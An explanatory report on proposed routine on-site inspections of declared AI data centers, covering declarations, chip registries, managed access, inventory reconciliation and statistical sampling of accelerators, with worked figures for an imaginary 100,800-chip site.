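# Routine on-site inspection of declared AI data centers

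## What an inspection is for and what stands inside an AI data center

Routine on-site inspection of AI data centers is a proposed way to check whether states and companies keep agreements about artificial intelligence. The operator of a data center, meaning the company that runs it and the state behind that company, would first submit a declaration, a written account of the site's chips, layout, power supply, networks and uses. Inspectors from the other party or an international body would then visit and compare the site with the declaration. Nuclear safeguards have worked similarly for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' accounts of their nuclear material by visiting the plants and measuring it. As of December 2026, no treaty provides for visits to AI data centers, so the evidence on how they might go comes from research on verification, from arms control and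 from checks on exported AI chips.

The research mostly assumes an agreement that limits how developers build or release powerful AI systems. For instance, a state might promise not to train systems above a certain size, or not to release any system before testing whether it would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Governments may refuse to make such promises if they cannot tell whether a rival is keeping them too, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this case for verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute.

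### Inside the building

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. During inference, the computer uses the finished model's weights to calculate an answer to a user's question. Training and inference run on the same machines and use largely the same arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Both are measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses, and a training threshold is the size above which an agreement forbids a run or requires permission for it.

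An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this arithmetic. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google has its own, the TPU. Several accelerators share a server with one or two ordinary processors, which run the operating system and send the accelerators their work. Servers stand in racks, which are steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. In recent large systems, the manufacturer designs the whole rack as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 design puts 72 accelerators in one rack, usually in 18 flat servers with four accelerators each, and links all 72 so closely that software can treat them almost as one processor.

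Those very fast links inside the rack are the scale-up network. A slower scale-out network, made of switches and optical fiber, connects the racks across the hall. Training a large model needs both, because the chips must keep sharing the adjustments each one computes with all the others. Storage servers hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save every so often so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Much of the remaining space holds power and cooling equipment, such as a substation, transformers, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. Nearly all the power that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Fans alone cannot remove that heat from the densest racks, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips.

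This report illustrates the steps of an inspection with an imaginary AI data center. The site's figures are round numbers for NVL72-type racks.

| The example site | |
|---|---|
| Racks | 1,400 |
| Accelerators per rack | 72 |
| Accelerators in all | 100,800 |
| Power per rack | about 130 kW |
| Computing load | about 182 MW |
| Chip-hours available per day | about 2.4 million |

A chip-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour. The computing load covers only the racks and excludes cooling. If each accelerator can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches a third of that in practice, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, and a tenth of the site (140 racks) could do so in about four and a half months. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

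### Why the checks go through the chips

Code, data and weights are files that fit on a few disks and can cross borders unseen, and the people who produce them can work anywhere. Accelerators are easier to monitor because they are expensive physical objects that draw a lot of power wherever they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. Covert buildings may be hard to detect, and any single large building matters less than it did because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and they come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

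In one proposed scheme, verifiers locate the chips once, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor them so that none goes missing. Visits could start immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras requires access to the building but no new technology. Alternatively, a chip could prove its own location by responding to signals from servers around the world, but the proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the response.

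However, computation is only a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues address how to verify a technical rule, such as a ceiling on operations, but not whether the rule serves its purpose. Better algorithms also achieve the same ability with fewer operations, which Scher and Thiergart count among the core difficulties of the whole effort. A threshold that looks strict when it is signed could therefore be loose a few years later, however good the inspectors are. Scher and Thiergart add that future rules may have to cover inference, or the further training that follows a model's main run.

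Inspecting only the largest data centers would raise a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart worry that operators determined to cheat could link several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips into one large training run, and they conclude that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring. The example site has twenty times as many chips as one such group, so no agreement that restricts large training runs could sensibly leave it out.

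### Four questions for a visit

Inspectors could go to a declared data center, one that its state or owner has reported to them, with any of these questions:

- Are the declared chips here?
- Are there other chips here, which the declaration leaves out?
- What are the chips doing now?
- What did they do before?

Inspectors check whether the declared chips are present by counting and identifying them. At the example site, they would want to see 1,400 racks, each with 72 accelerators of the declared model. A shortfall is worrying mainly because the missing chips may be in an unknown building, where 140 racks would be enough for the four-and-a-half-month run described above.

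Looking for undeclared chips is a different job from checking declared ones. The operator leads inspectors to the declared racks, but extra chips would be in places nobody points out, such as a locked hall or an annex on the same power line. A visit can show that a declared site holds no extra chips, but not whether an undeclared site exists elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of chip production seem more likely to reveal a hidden site than any visit to a declared one.

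An inspector standing next to the chips can't easily tell what they are currently computing. A busy rack is loud and hot whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying the work from outside measures such as power consumption is probably difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state bent on deception, but they are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code. An operator who knows the date of the visit can also pause one job and start another.

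Past runs are harder still to check, because a run that finished last month may leave no mark on the racks. Inspectors would have to rely on records. The main proposal is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what the chips did. The verifier tests the entries, for example by rerunning a small part of a declared workload, and then adds up the chip-hours to see whether enough remain unexplained for a violation. The verified entries would have to cover nearly all of the chip-hours. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 33 million chip-hours, and the example site has about 880 million in a year, so the forbidden run would fit in the gap if 4 percent of the year were unexplained.

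Checking how hardware is used is also more intrusive for the operator than checking what is present. A count reveals the floor plan and the scale of the investment, but checking use can expose the weights, data and code, which a company or state most wants to protect. Re-running a workload would also require a computing facility that both sides trust with those secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. That seems right for checking what is present, but access helps less with checking use because more of it brings inspectors closer to the secrets.

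Baker and colleagues look for ways around this that protect confidential material. They describe six possible, largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work if the staff were loyal and well briefed. Baker and colleagues judge that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until research is much further along.

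### The talks, and the checks that already exist

Governments have not come close to negotiating any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US government, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A Euronews headline from the same month read *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

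Some researchers are working on verification ahead of the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look for lessons in past US-Chinese cooperation and argue that verification could let the two countries work together on more AI risks.

The closest existing equivalent to an inspection is the post-shipment verification used in export control. An officer from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, visits the foreign buyer after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be and are used as promised. The officer cannot force entry, so the visit depends on the cooperation of the buyer and the host government, though the buyer can lose future deliveries if the visit is refused. These checks are narrower than treaty inspections. They cover particular shipments of goods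 under US export control, not chips from other sources on the same site, and no one makes equivalent visits to data centers in the United States.

Nvidia also visits customers to check whether its chips are where the buyers said they would be. A manufacturer knows its own products better than any official, but it also wants to keep selling them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and one company, Megaspeed, and adds that some of those chips may have gone to China.

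A location check also misses remote customers, such as a company in Beijing that rents accelerators in a third country and uses them over the internet. The Bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, filed by the Bureau on November 16, 2026 and in effect three days later, narrows that position. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license.

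The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Each accelerator at the example site performs 2,500 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so it scores 40,000. Three hundred of them reach the threshold and fill just over four racks.

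The opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists license requirements, due diligence on customers and their owners, and reporting. It also lists import restrictions and tighter controls as threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. It does not list site checks. So an American officer doing a post-shipment verification at the example site could find all 1,400 racks in place and still not know whether five of them were working for a customer in Beijing.

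## The declaration and the terms of access

Inspectors check a site against its declaration, so an inspection can be no more precise than the declaration. Suppose the operator of the example site declared only an address and "about 100,000 GPUs", and the inspectors then counted 1,320 racks holding 95,040 GPUs, with 80 racks missing. The operator could answer that 95,040 is about 100,000, and the inspectors would have no grounds to object. Yet the 80 missing racks, installed in another building, could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

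The word "GPUs" is also imprecise, because it covers chips of different speeds. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, performs 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, against 2,500 trillion for the accelerators at the example site. An operator who swapped every chip for an H100 would still have the declared number of GPUs, but only two fifths of the computing power. If the declaration didn't list serial numbers, the operator could also move the same racks between sites and show them to two teams of inspectors.

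### What the operator declares

Arms-control treaties require much more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare the coordinates of any chemical weapons store, a site diagram showing the boundary and bunkers, and an inventory of the type, size, number and fill of the containers. The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, publishes the text. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a database of the numbers, types and locations of the items it limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017).

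*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a detailed proposal for AI chips. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold that two of the example site's 25,200 servers would together exceed. The state would record the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days.

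The draft leaves open how exact a location must be. If an address were enough, inspectors could only ask whether a certain chip was somewhere among 1,400 racks. If the declaration ties each serial number to a place in a rack, they can pick a place after they arrive and ask to see the chip that belongs there. The operator wrote down the number without knowing which place they would pick. A full declaration for the example site might look like this:

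| Part | Entry for the example site | What inspectors can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,800 accelerators in racks, each with model, serial number, hall, rack and server | Whether a chosen place holds the declared chip |
| Floor plan | Four halls of 350 racks, and the use of every other room | Whether the plan leaves out a room or misstates its use |
| Electrical diagram | The path from the substation to each row of racks | Whether a cable feeds a room with no declared chips |
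| Network diagram | The switches between racks, and every link out of the building | Whether undeclared chips share the network |
| Spares and returns | 252 spare servers in one storeroom, and a log of repairs | Whether a server missing from its rack is where the log puts it |
| Planned changes | A fifth hall, due in nine months | Whether building work matches the notice |

The floor plan also has to cover the rooms without chips. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its declared design to find secret rooms, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts this practice to AI data centers. The operator would declare what each room is for, and inspectors would check the rooms declared to hold no chips.

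The boundary on the plan should also include the data center's loading yard and any warehouse across the street, because leaving them out could create a gap in inspections. In START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, a site diagram fixed the area open to inspection. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the roads between separate parts of a base lay outside the inspection site, and inspectors could not examine a container on such a road until it entered the site.

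Spares and repairs can involve many accelerators. If the example site keeps one spare server for every hundred in use, the 252 spares hold 1,008 accelerators, enough to fill 14 racks. If three servers a day left for repair and nobody checked that they came back, 4,380 accelerators would be unaccounted for after a year, enough for some 60 racks. Scher and colleagues therefore count broken chips as working ones until an international technical body has certified their destruction.

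Under the chemical convention, a state must give 180 days' notice before it alters a declared facility for the most dangerous chemicals, while a plant that handles a less dangerous group can declare an additional planned activity as late as five days before it starts. Half a year's notice seems reasonable for a new data hall, but a technician replacing a failed server at night can't wait even five days. The operator could log such swaps as they happen and give inspectors the current log when they arrive, before they choose which racks to inspect.

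### How chips enter and leave the registry

A registry that combined all the declarations would reveal any chip that two sites had declared. It should also record who owns each chip, because one company may own the chips, another may own the building, and a third may rent the computing time. Inspectors can then compare the owner's purchase records with the site's list.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitors track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster. Any later move needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch it. For a shipment between countries, both governments coordinate the route, custody and receipt with that body. Each departure in one site's record should then match an arrival in another's, so a chip that never arrived would be noticeable. A chip leaves the registry only when it is destroyed under supervision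 and its destruction is certified.

At three failed servers a day, the two-week wait would leave about 42 broken servers waiting at any time, which an operator could tolerate. Separate approval for every box would be more of a nuisance, so routine repairs would probably need a standing permit for a named repairer. An operator might also respond to a request to see a particular chip by saying that it left the day before. To prevent this, Baker suggests that sites hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

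Chips that have already been sold are the hardest to register. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to find and declare them, using sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews with data center technicians and, where it suspects smuggling, the police. Until outsiders can check that work, the registry's completeness depends on how willing each government is to find and declare its chips.

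Governments would also have to decide who may read the registry. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for the name, location and main activities of another member's declared plant in the less dangerous group, but they do not receive its production capacity or quantities. An international body could likewise keep the serial numbers confidential and give other states only the totals. Rivals that send their own inspectors would need the full lists, much as Washington and Moscow exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under START.

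### The first visit

The first visit gives inspectors a baseline for judging everything they find later. Under the chemical convention, it comes promptly after the declaration. Inspectors verify the declaration, gather information for planning later visits, and work on a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections at that site will run. START had twelve kinds of on-site inspection, and the Federation of American Scientists' online description of the treaty lists "baseline data inspections" first. New START dropped them because the United States already had baseline data from its START inspections between 1994 and 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

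At the example site, the first team would walk through every room with the floor plan, follow the cables from the substation, check all 1,400 rack positions and read serial numbers, probably on a random sample of servers. It would also agree with the operator on the routes later teams will take and what the operator may cover. The chemical convention lets inspectors keep a sealed container of photographs and plans at the site for later visits. The same arrangement would suit a data center, since an operator may agree to more detailed drawings if they never leave the building.

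A baseline can match the declaration and still miss racks that the operator moved before declaring. If the operator moves 140 racks to a secret building and then declares the remaining 1,260, every rack and serial number will match, and inspectors will confirm a total that is 140 too low.

### Moving through the halls

Inspections need the host state's consent. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that states may see inspections as intrusive and object on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. Much of the bargaining would be over what inspectors may see and touch.

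A visitor walking past a rack can't see model weights or customer data, and would need a connection, a smuggled device or a stolen disk to take them. Circuit boards, cooling designs and the wiring between racks are visible, and a photograph could reveal their details. Covers therefore protect the hardware designs, while rules about instruments and who touches the machines protect the weights and customer data.

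The chemical convention's fullest rules on covering equipment apply to challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. Under these managed access rules, the host may remove papers, shroud computers, log them off, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that a covered object has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of the shroud or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The host may use these rights to protect national security but not to conceal a violation. At declared sites with a facility agreement, inspectors have unimpeded access within the limits the agreement sets.

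A shroud at the example site could hide the boards but leave the serial labels visible and let inspectors count the accelerators. New START inspections used a similar method. Baker recounts that the host opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

START inspectors moved with escorts, spoke to staff only through them and could not interfere with the site's work. But an operator that controls the whole route could keep inspectors away from racks it wants to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this in routine inspections by letting inspectors choose which items to examine. Data center inspections could combine the two approaches, with a fixed route to each hall and a free choice of racks inside it.

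Both treaties leave the handling of equipment to the host. The chemical convention bars inspectors from operating a facility, so they ask the site's representative to do what they need. Under the US State Department's text of the START protocol, only the host used the cameras, at the inspectors' request, and took two instant photographs so that each side could keep one. An inspector and an escort signed every measurement immediately. At the example site, the operator's technician would slide out the chosen server, and the inspectors would keep it in sight until it was back in the rack, because it could otherwise be swapped for a different one.

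START also required the two sides to agree on the specifications of inspection instruments in advance. The host examined the instruments each time they entered the country and could impound any capable of more than the inspection required. Modern instruments are harder to check, because even a barcode scanner has a processor, memory and perhaps a radio, and a quick look won't rule out a hidden function. The inspectors could bring several identical scanners and let the host choose some to take apart. Paper notes are safer still. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a facility where they oversee training.

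START inspectors were citizens of the rival state, and the host could reject a proposed inspector only over a criminal indictment, a conviction or an earlier expulsion. On a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member of the team may come from the accusing or the accused state. A state is more likely to believe inspectors who are its own citizens, but the operator has more reason to fear inspectors from a rival state. A mixed team, with members from both rivals and from third countries, might be acceptable to both sides if no rival inspector is ever alone with the equipment.

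### The fear of espionage

The operator's basic objection is that inspectors may be spies. States had the same concern about nuclear inspections. Baker quotes a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency who writes that states feared, and still fear, industrial espionage by inspectors. Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure. Baker expects owners of AI chips to worry about saboteurs as well.

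The usual reply is to cite the agency's record. One of its reports, which Baker also quotes, found no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, and no government had complained of one. This is good evidence that the agency handles its files carefully, but weaker evidence that nothing was stolen, because a state would not have complained about a theft it never noticed.

Baker also points out that states have let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and that the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors come close to their missiles. Baker therefore argues that the secrecy problem for AI would be manageable, provided that someone first develops secure and private ways to check the chips, which is a large condition. Stolen weights are a finished product, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuge. The nuclear precedents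 support visits that count hardware and connect nothing to it, but they give less support to visits that open logs and code.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements. They propose putting special verification hardware inside data centers and running the tests in a separate data center that both sides have checked, so that the tests don't reveal secrets. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

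Reciprocal inspections may help in the meantime. When other countries feared that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers offered their own commercial plants for inspection. American and Chinese companies would find visits easier to accept if their competitors had to host them too.

For the most sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. But a military data center is both a likely candidate for this exception and a tempting place for a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If the example site had a military customer, the operator could move that customer's racks to a separate building before the baseline visit and negotiate separate terms for that building, so that protecting the customer's secrets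 would not keep inspectors out of the other halls.

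## Counting the chips

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they come in whole units. A uranium plant handles gas, powder and scrap, which its operator can only weigh and analyze, so the total in the records never quite equals the total on hand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium, according to its glossary of safeguards terms. At a site that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies or a data center's chips, the two totals should match, and any difference needs investigating.

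The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* describes how nuclear inspectors count items and measure some of them with scales, radiation detectors and laboratory tests. Chip inspectors could divide the work in a similar way. At the example site, they can count all 1,400 racks and the fronts of all 25,200 servers from the aisles. One person could count the racks in about two hours, at five seconds a rack. But inspectors can't see the four accelerators inside a server from the front, so an empty case would pass the count. Inspectors have to open some servers to find empty cases.

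### Freezing movements and reconciling the books

From the start of the count until inspectors finish, no server or crate leaves a hall or the building unless an inspector has examined it. Otherwise the operator could carry servers from a hall that inspectors have checked to one they haven't. Baker would station inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the site to examine whatever comes out.

The machines can keep running during the freeze. Some servers will fail, but technicians can leave them switched off in their racks until the count is over. Large training jobs already have ways to cope with missing servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta keep a few GPUs on standby to replace failed ones.

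The operator then hands over its current log of arrivals, departures and swaps, and inspectors work out how many servers should be on site. This figure, which nuclear inspectors call the book inventory, is the last verified count plus the servers that have arrived since, minus those that have left. Suppose the last count at the example site was 90 days ago, three servers a day have gone away for repair, and each takes two weeks to come back.

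| Servers at the example site | |
|---|---|
| Last verified count, including 252 spares | 25,452 |
| Sent for repair since then | −270 |
| Returned or replaced since then | +228 |
| Book inventory | 25,410 |
| Counted by inspectors | 25,408 |
| Unaccounted for | 2 |

A gap of less than one part in ten thousand would be undetectable in a plutonium plant, but here it means that two specific servers, with eight accelerators in total, are not in their logged locations, and the operator has to find them.

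Operators of large machines already keep records like these. *Aurora* (2025), which describes the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mentions a central database that combines a live inventory of components with records of failures and maintenance. Since the operator enters the data itself, inspectors would also compare the database with documents from other firms, such as the repairer's receipts and the carrier's delivery notes.

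### Drawing the sample

Inspectors rarely need to open every server, because a random sample can reveal a large shortfall with far less work. *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, which Piepel and Brouns prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives sampling plans for nuclear inventories, which raise the same problem.

Suppose that the declaration lists N chips and that D of them are false, meaning that inspectors who open the declared place will not find the declared chip. Inspectors check n places at random. Any one false chip escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Inspectors decide in advance what chance of missing every false chip they will accept, call it β, and solve for n:

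n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA's statistics manual for safeguards applies this formula to a plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms of uranium each. An operator would have to empty 75 containers to get 1,500 kilograms, and inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of missing all 75 must check 470. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that its result exceeds the exact sample size by at most three items in the cases that matter for safeguards.

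If 1 percent of the chips at the example site are missing, D is 1,008, and inspectors need to check 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. As a rough check, each random choice has a 99 percent chance of landing on a genuine chip, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If only 0.1 percent are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000 chips.

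The sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A site ten times as large would also need about 300 checks to find a 1 percent shortfall. But 1 percent of that site is 10,080 chips, and to find 1,008 missing chips there, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

The 300 chips sit in about 270 different racks, because a few racks come up more than once. If 14 racks were entirely false, the formula with N = 1,400 and D = 14 shows that inspectors would also need to check about 270 racks, so they should spread the sample out. Opening five racks completely would let them read more chips (360) with less walking, but would give them only a 5 percent chance of hitting one of the 14.

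An operator who wants to take chips will choose the pattern that is hardest to find. The IAEA's manual assumes that a cheat falsifies as few items as possible and takes as much as possible from each. In a data center, that means emptying whole servers rather than taking one accelerator from each of many. Inspectors can therefore draw servers at random and read all four accelerators in each. To detect the emptying of 252 servers among 25,200, they would open 298. The same 298 checks would almost certainly catch an operator who instead took one accelerator from each of 1,008 servers.

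The formula also treats all items as equally valuable. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines what happens when containers in one group hold different amounts of material. Data centers with several chip models have the same problem. If half of the example site's chips were H100s, an operator could remove 1 percent of the site's computing power by taking about 700 of the faster chips, and a sample of 300 would have about an 88 percent chance of catching this, instead of 95 percent. Inspectors can avoid this drop by sampling each model separately.

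The draw has to come after the freeze and after the operator hands over the log, and neither side should be able to control it. Dice thrown in front of both teams would be enough. Inspectors should then announce the chosen places a few at a time, because an operator who had the full list on the first morning could move accelerators from servers inspectors had already checked to empty ones further down the list.

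### Opening racks and reading identifiers

For each chosen place, the operator's technician shuts the server down, disconnects it, slides it out and removes the cover. Inspectors read the serial number on each accelerator and compare it with the entry for that hall, rack and server. They need to see all four accelerators, because a server with two missing looks the same from the front as a full one. The manual describes a simple test for a similar problem in nuclear plants, in which an inspector tips a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should. This test detects a container that is mostly empty, but not one that is missing only a little material.

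Management software could list every serial number in the building within minutes, without anyone opening a rack. But the operator runs that software and could falsify the list, and printed labels can be false too, so inspectors need a separate way to prove that a chip is genuine.

Opening a server also interrupts the job running on it. If one training run used the whole site, it might have to restart from its last checkpoint each time. Salpekar and colleagues report that such a restart can take 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, so 298 separate interruptions would stop the run for about 50 hours. If inspectors announced the servers in ten batches of about 30, the restarts would take less than two hours in total. Larger batches give the operator more warning, but the operator could do little with a few minutes' notice if each batch covers a single hall and an inspector watches its doors.

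### Failed, spare and returned servers

Chips break, and the inventory records change each time a broken chip is moved. Published failure rates vary widely. On a training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. They also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. The first figure implies about 58 interruptions a day at the example site, and the second about 80. GPU faults, mostly in memory, caused about 31 percent of Meta's interruptions. At that share, they would cause 18 to 25 interruptions a day at the example site.

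Many of these faults don't require a new part. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 older GPUs. Engineers solved 50 of them by restarting software or rebooting a server. The other eight, or 14 percent, required a replacement part, which was sometimes a network card or an ordinary processor rather than a GPU. Restarting seems to work less often in large training jobs on newer chips. *Leto* (2026) cites data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, on 19 such jobs, in which restarting on the same hardware solved only 22.7 percent of failures. The rest presumably needed a reset, a repair or a replacement.

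If 14 percent of GPU faults sent a server away for repair, the example site would lose about three a day, as in the table above. If 77 percent did, it would lose almost 20. The true number is probably in between, since a reset fixes some of those faults. Meta's earlier training run for Llama 3.1 also falls in this range. Lockwood, in online notes on the reliability of large computers, lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during that run, over 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. That is about 6 percent of the GPUs a year, or 17 a day at the example site.

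Other sources report higher rates for some equipment. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing vendor repair. New clusters can fail much more often at first. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate started at 2 percent before engineers cut it to 0.1 percent. Newer chips can also have more errors. *Leto* cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

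Inspectors ask for the current log before drawing the sample because of these swap rates. If they relied on a registry entry that was 90 days old, at three swaps a day it would be wrong for 270 servers, and a sample of 298 would turn up about three innocent mismatches. At 20 swaps a day, the sample would turn up about 21, and inspectors would struggle to pick out a real theft among them. With an accurate log, they should find no innocent mismatches, so they can ask about every mismatch they find.

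Failed servers that are still in their racks go into the draw like any others. Spares in the storeroom aren't running any work, so inspectors can open all of them without stopping a job. If 42 of the 252 spares have replaced servers that are away, 210 remain in the storeroom.

Servers at the repairer's workshop are the weakest part of the count, because inspectors cannot see them. An operator could send healthy servers away as broken and install them in an undeclared building. Published failure rates vary so much that a site could report twice as many failures as its neighbor without looking suspicious. Slow repairs would not look suspicious either. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, found that repair times depended mainly on the schedules of outside servicing firms. If 20 servers left each day and each stayed away for two weeks, 280 would be out at any time.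 They would hold 1,120 accelerators, more than the 1 percent shortfall that the sample can detect.

Inspectors therefore have to follow individual serial numbers. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear shipments, matching each one that leaves a site with a receipt at its destination. The repairer would report the serial number of every server it received, sent back or scrapped, and inspectors could visit its workshop and look for a few of the servers that should be there. If the repairer sent a replacement with a new serial number, the operator would log it as a new server, and the old one would stay on record until someone certified that it had been destroyed.

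Chips may stay in inventory for many years. In a commentary, Goedecke writes that there is little good data on how long AI chips last, but cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

### How large a shortfall matters

The 1 percent in the calculations above is only an example. Nuclear inspectors use a fixed "significant quantity" for each material: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. They also consider how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which the IAEA puts at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

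For chips, the natural equivalent is the number that could finish a forbidden training run before the next count. That number depends on the agreement's training threshold and the time between counts. The figures below assume a year between counts and that chips reach a third of their peak speed, as before.

| Largest run allowed | Chips that could exceed it in a year | Share of the example site | Random chips to check for a 95% chance |
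|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 3,800 | 3.8% | about 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 380 | 0.38% | about 790 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 38 | 0.04% | about 7,600 |

A shortfall of 1 percent is not very alarming if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, because the 1,008 missing chips would need almost four years to reach it. They would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. Scher and colleagues propose the lower limit in their draft treaty, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

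Two missing servers would be enough to break the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored groups of chips. Inspectors would have to open about 19,600 of the 25,200 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two gaps, so sampling would save little work. An agreement this strict would need a way to account for every chip without opening the servers, or its parties would have to accept that visits would miss small thefts.

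Nuclear authorities also have to decide how small a shortfall a sample should catch. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* bases sample sizes for US Department of Energy inventories on a minimum detectable defect rate, the smallest share of false items the sample is meant to reveal. If an AI agreement set that rate at 3 percent, inspectors at the example site would check only 100 chips. But 3 percent of the site is 42 racks, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 months. The 95 percent chance of detection is also a choice. The IAEA's glossary gives an example in which inspectors check fresh reactor fuel with only a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects. At that level, inspectors could look for a 1 percent shortfall at the example site by opening 70 servers.

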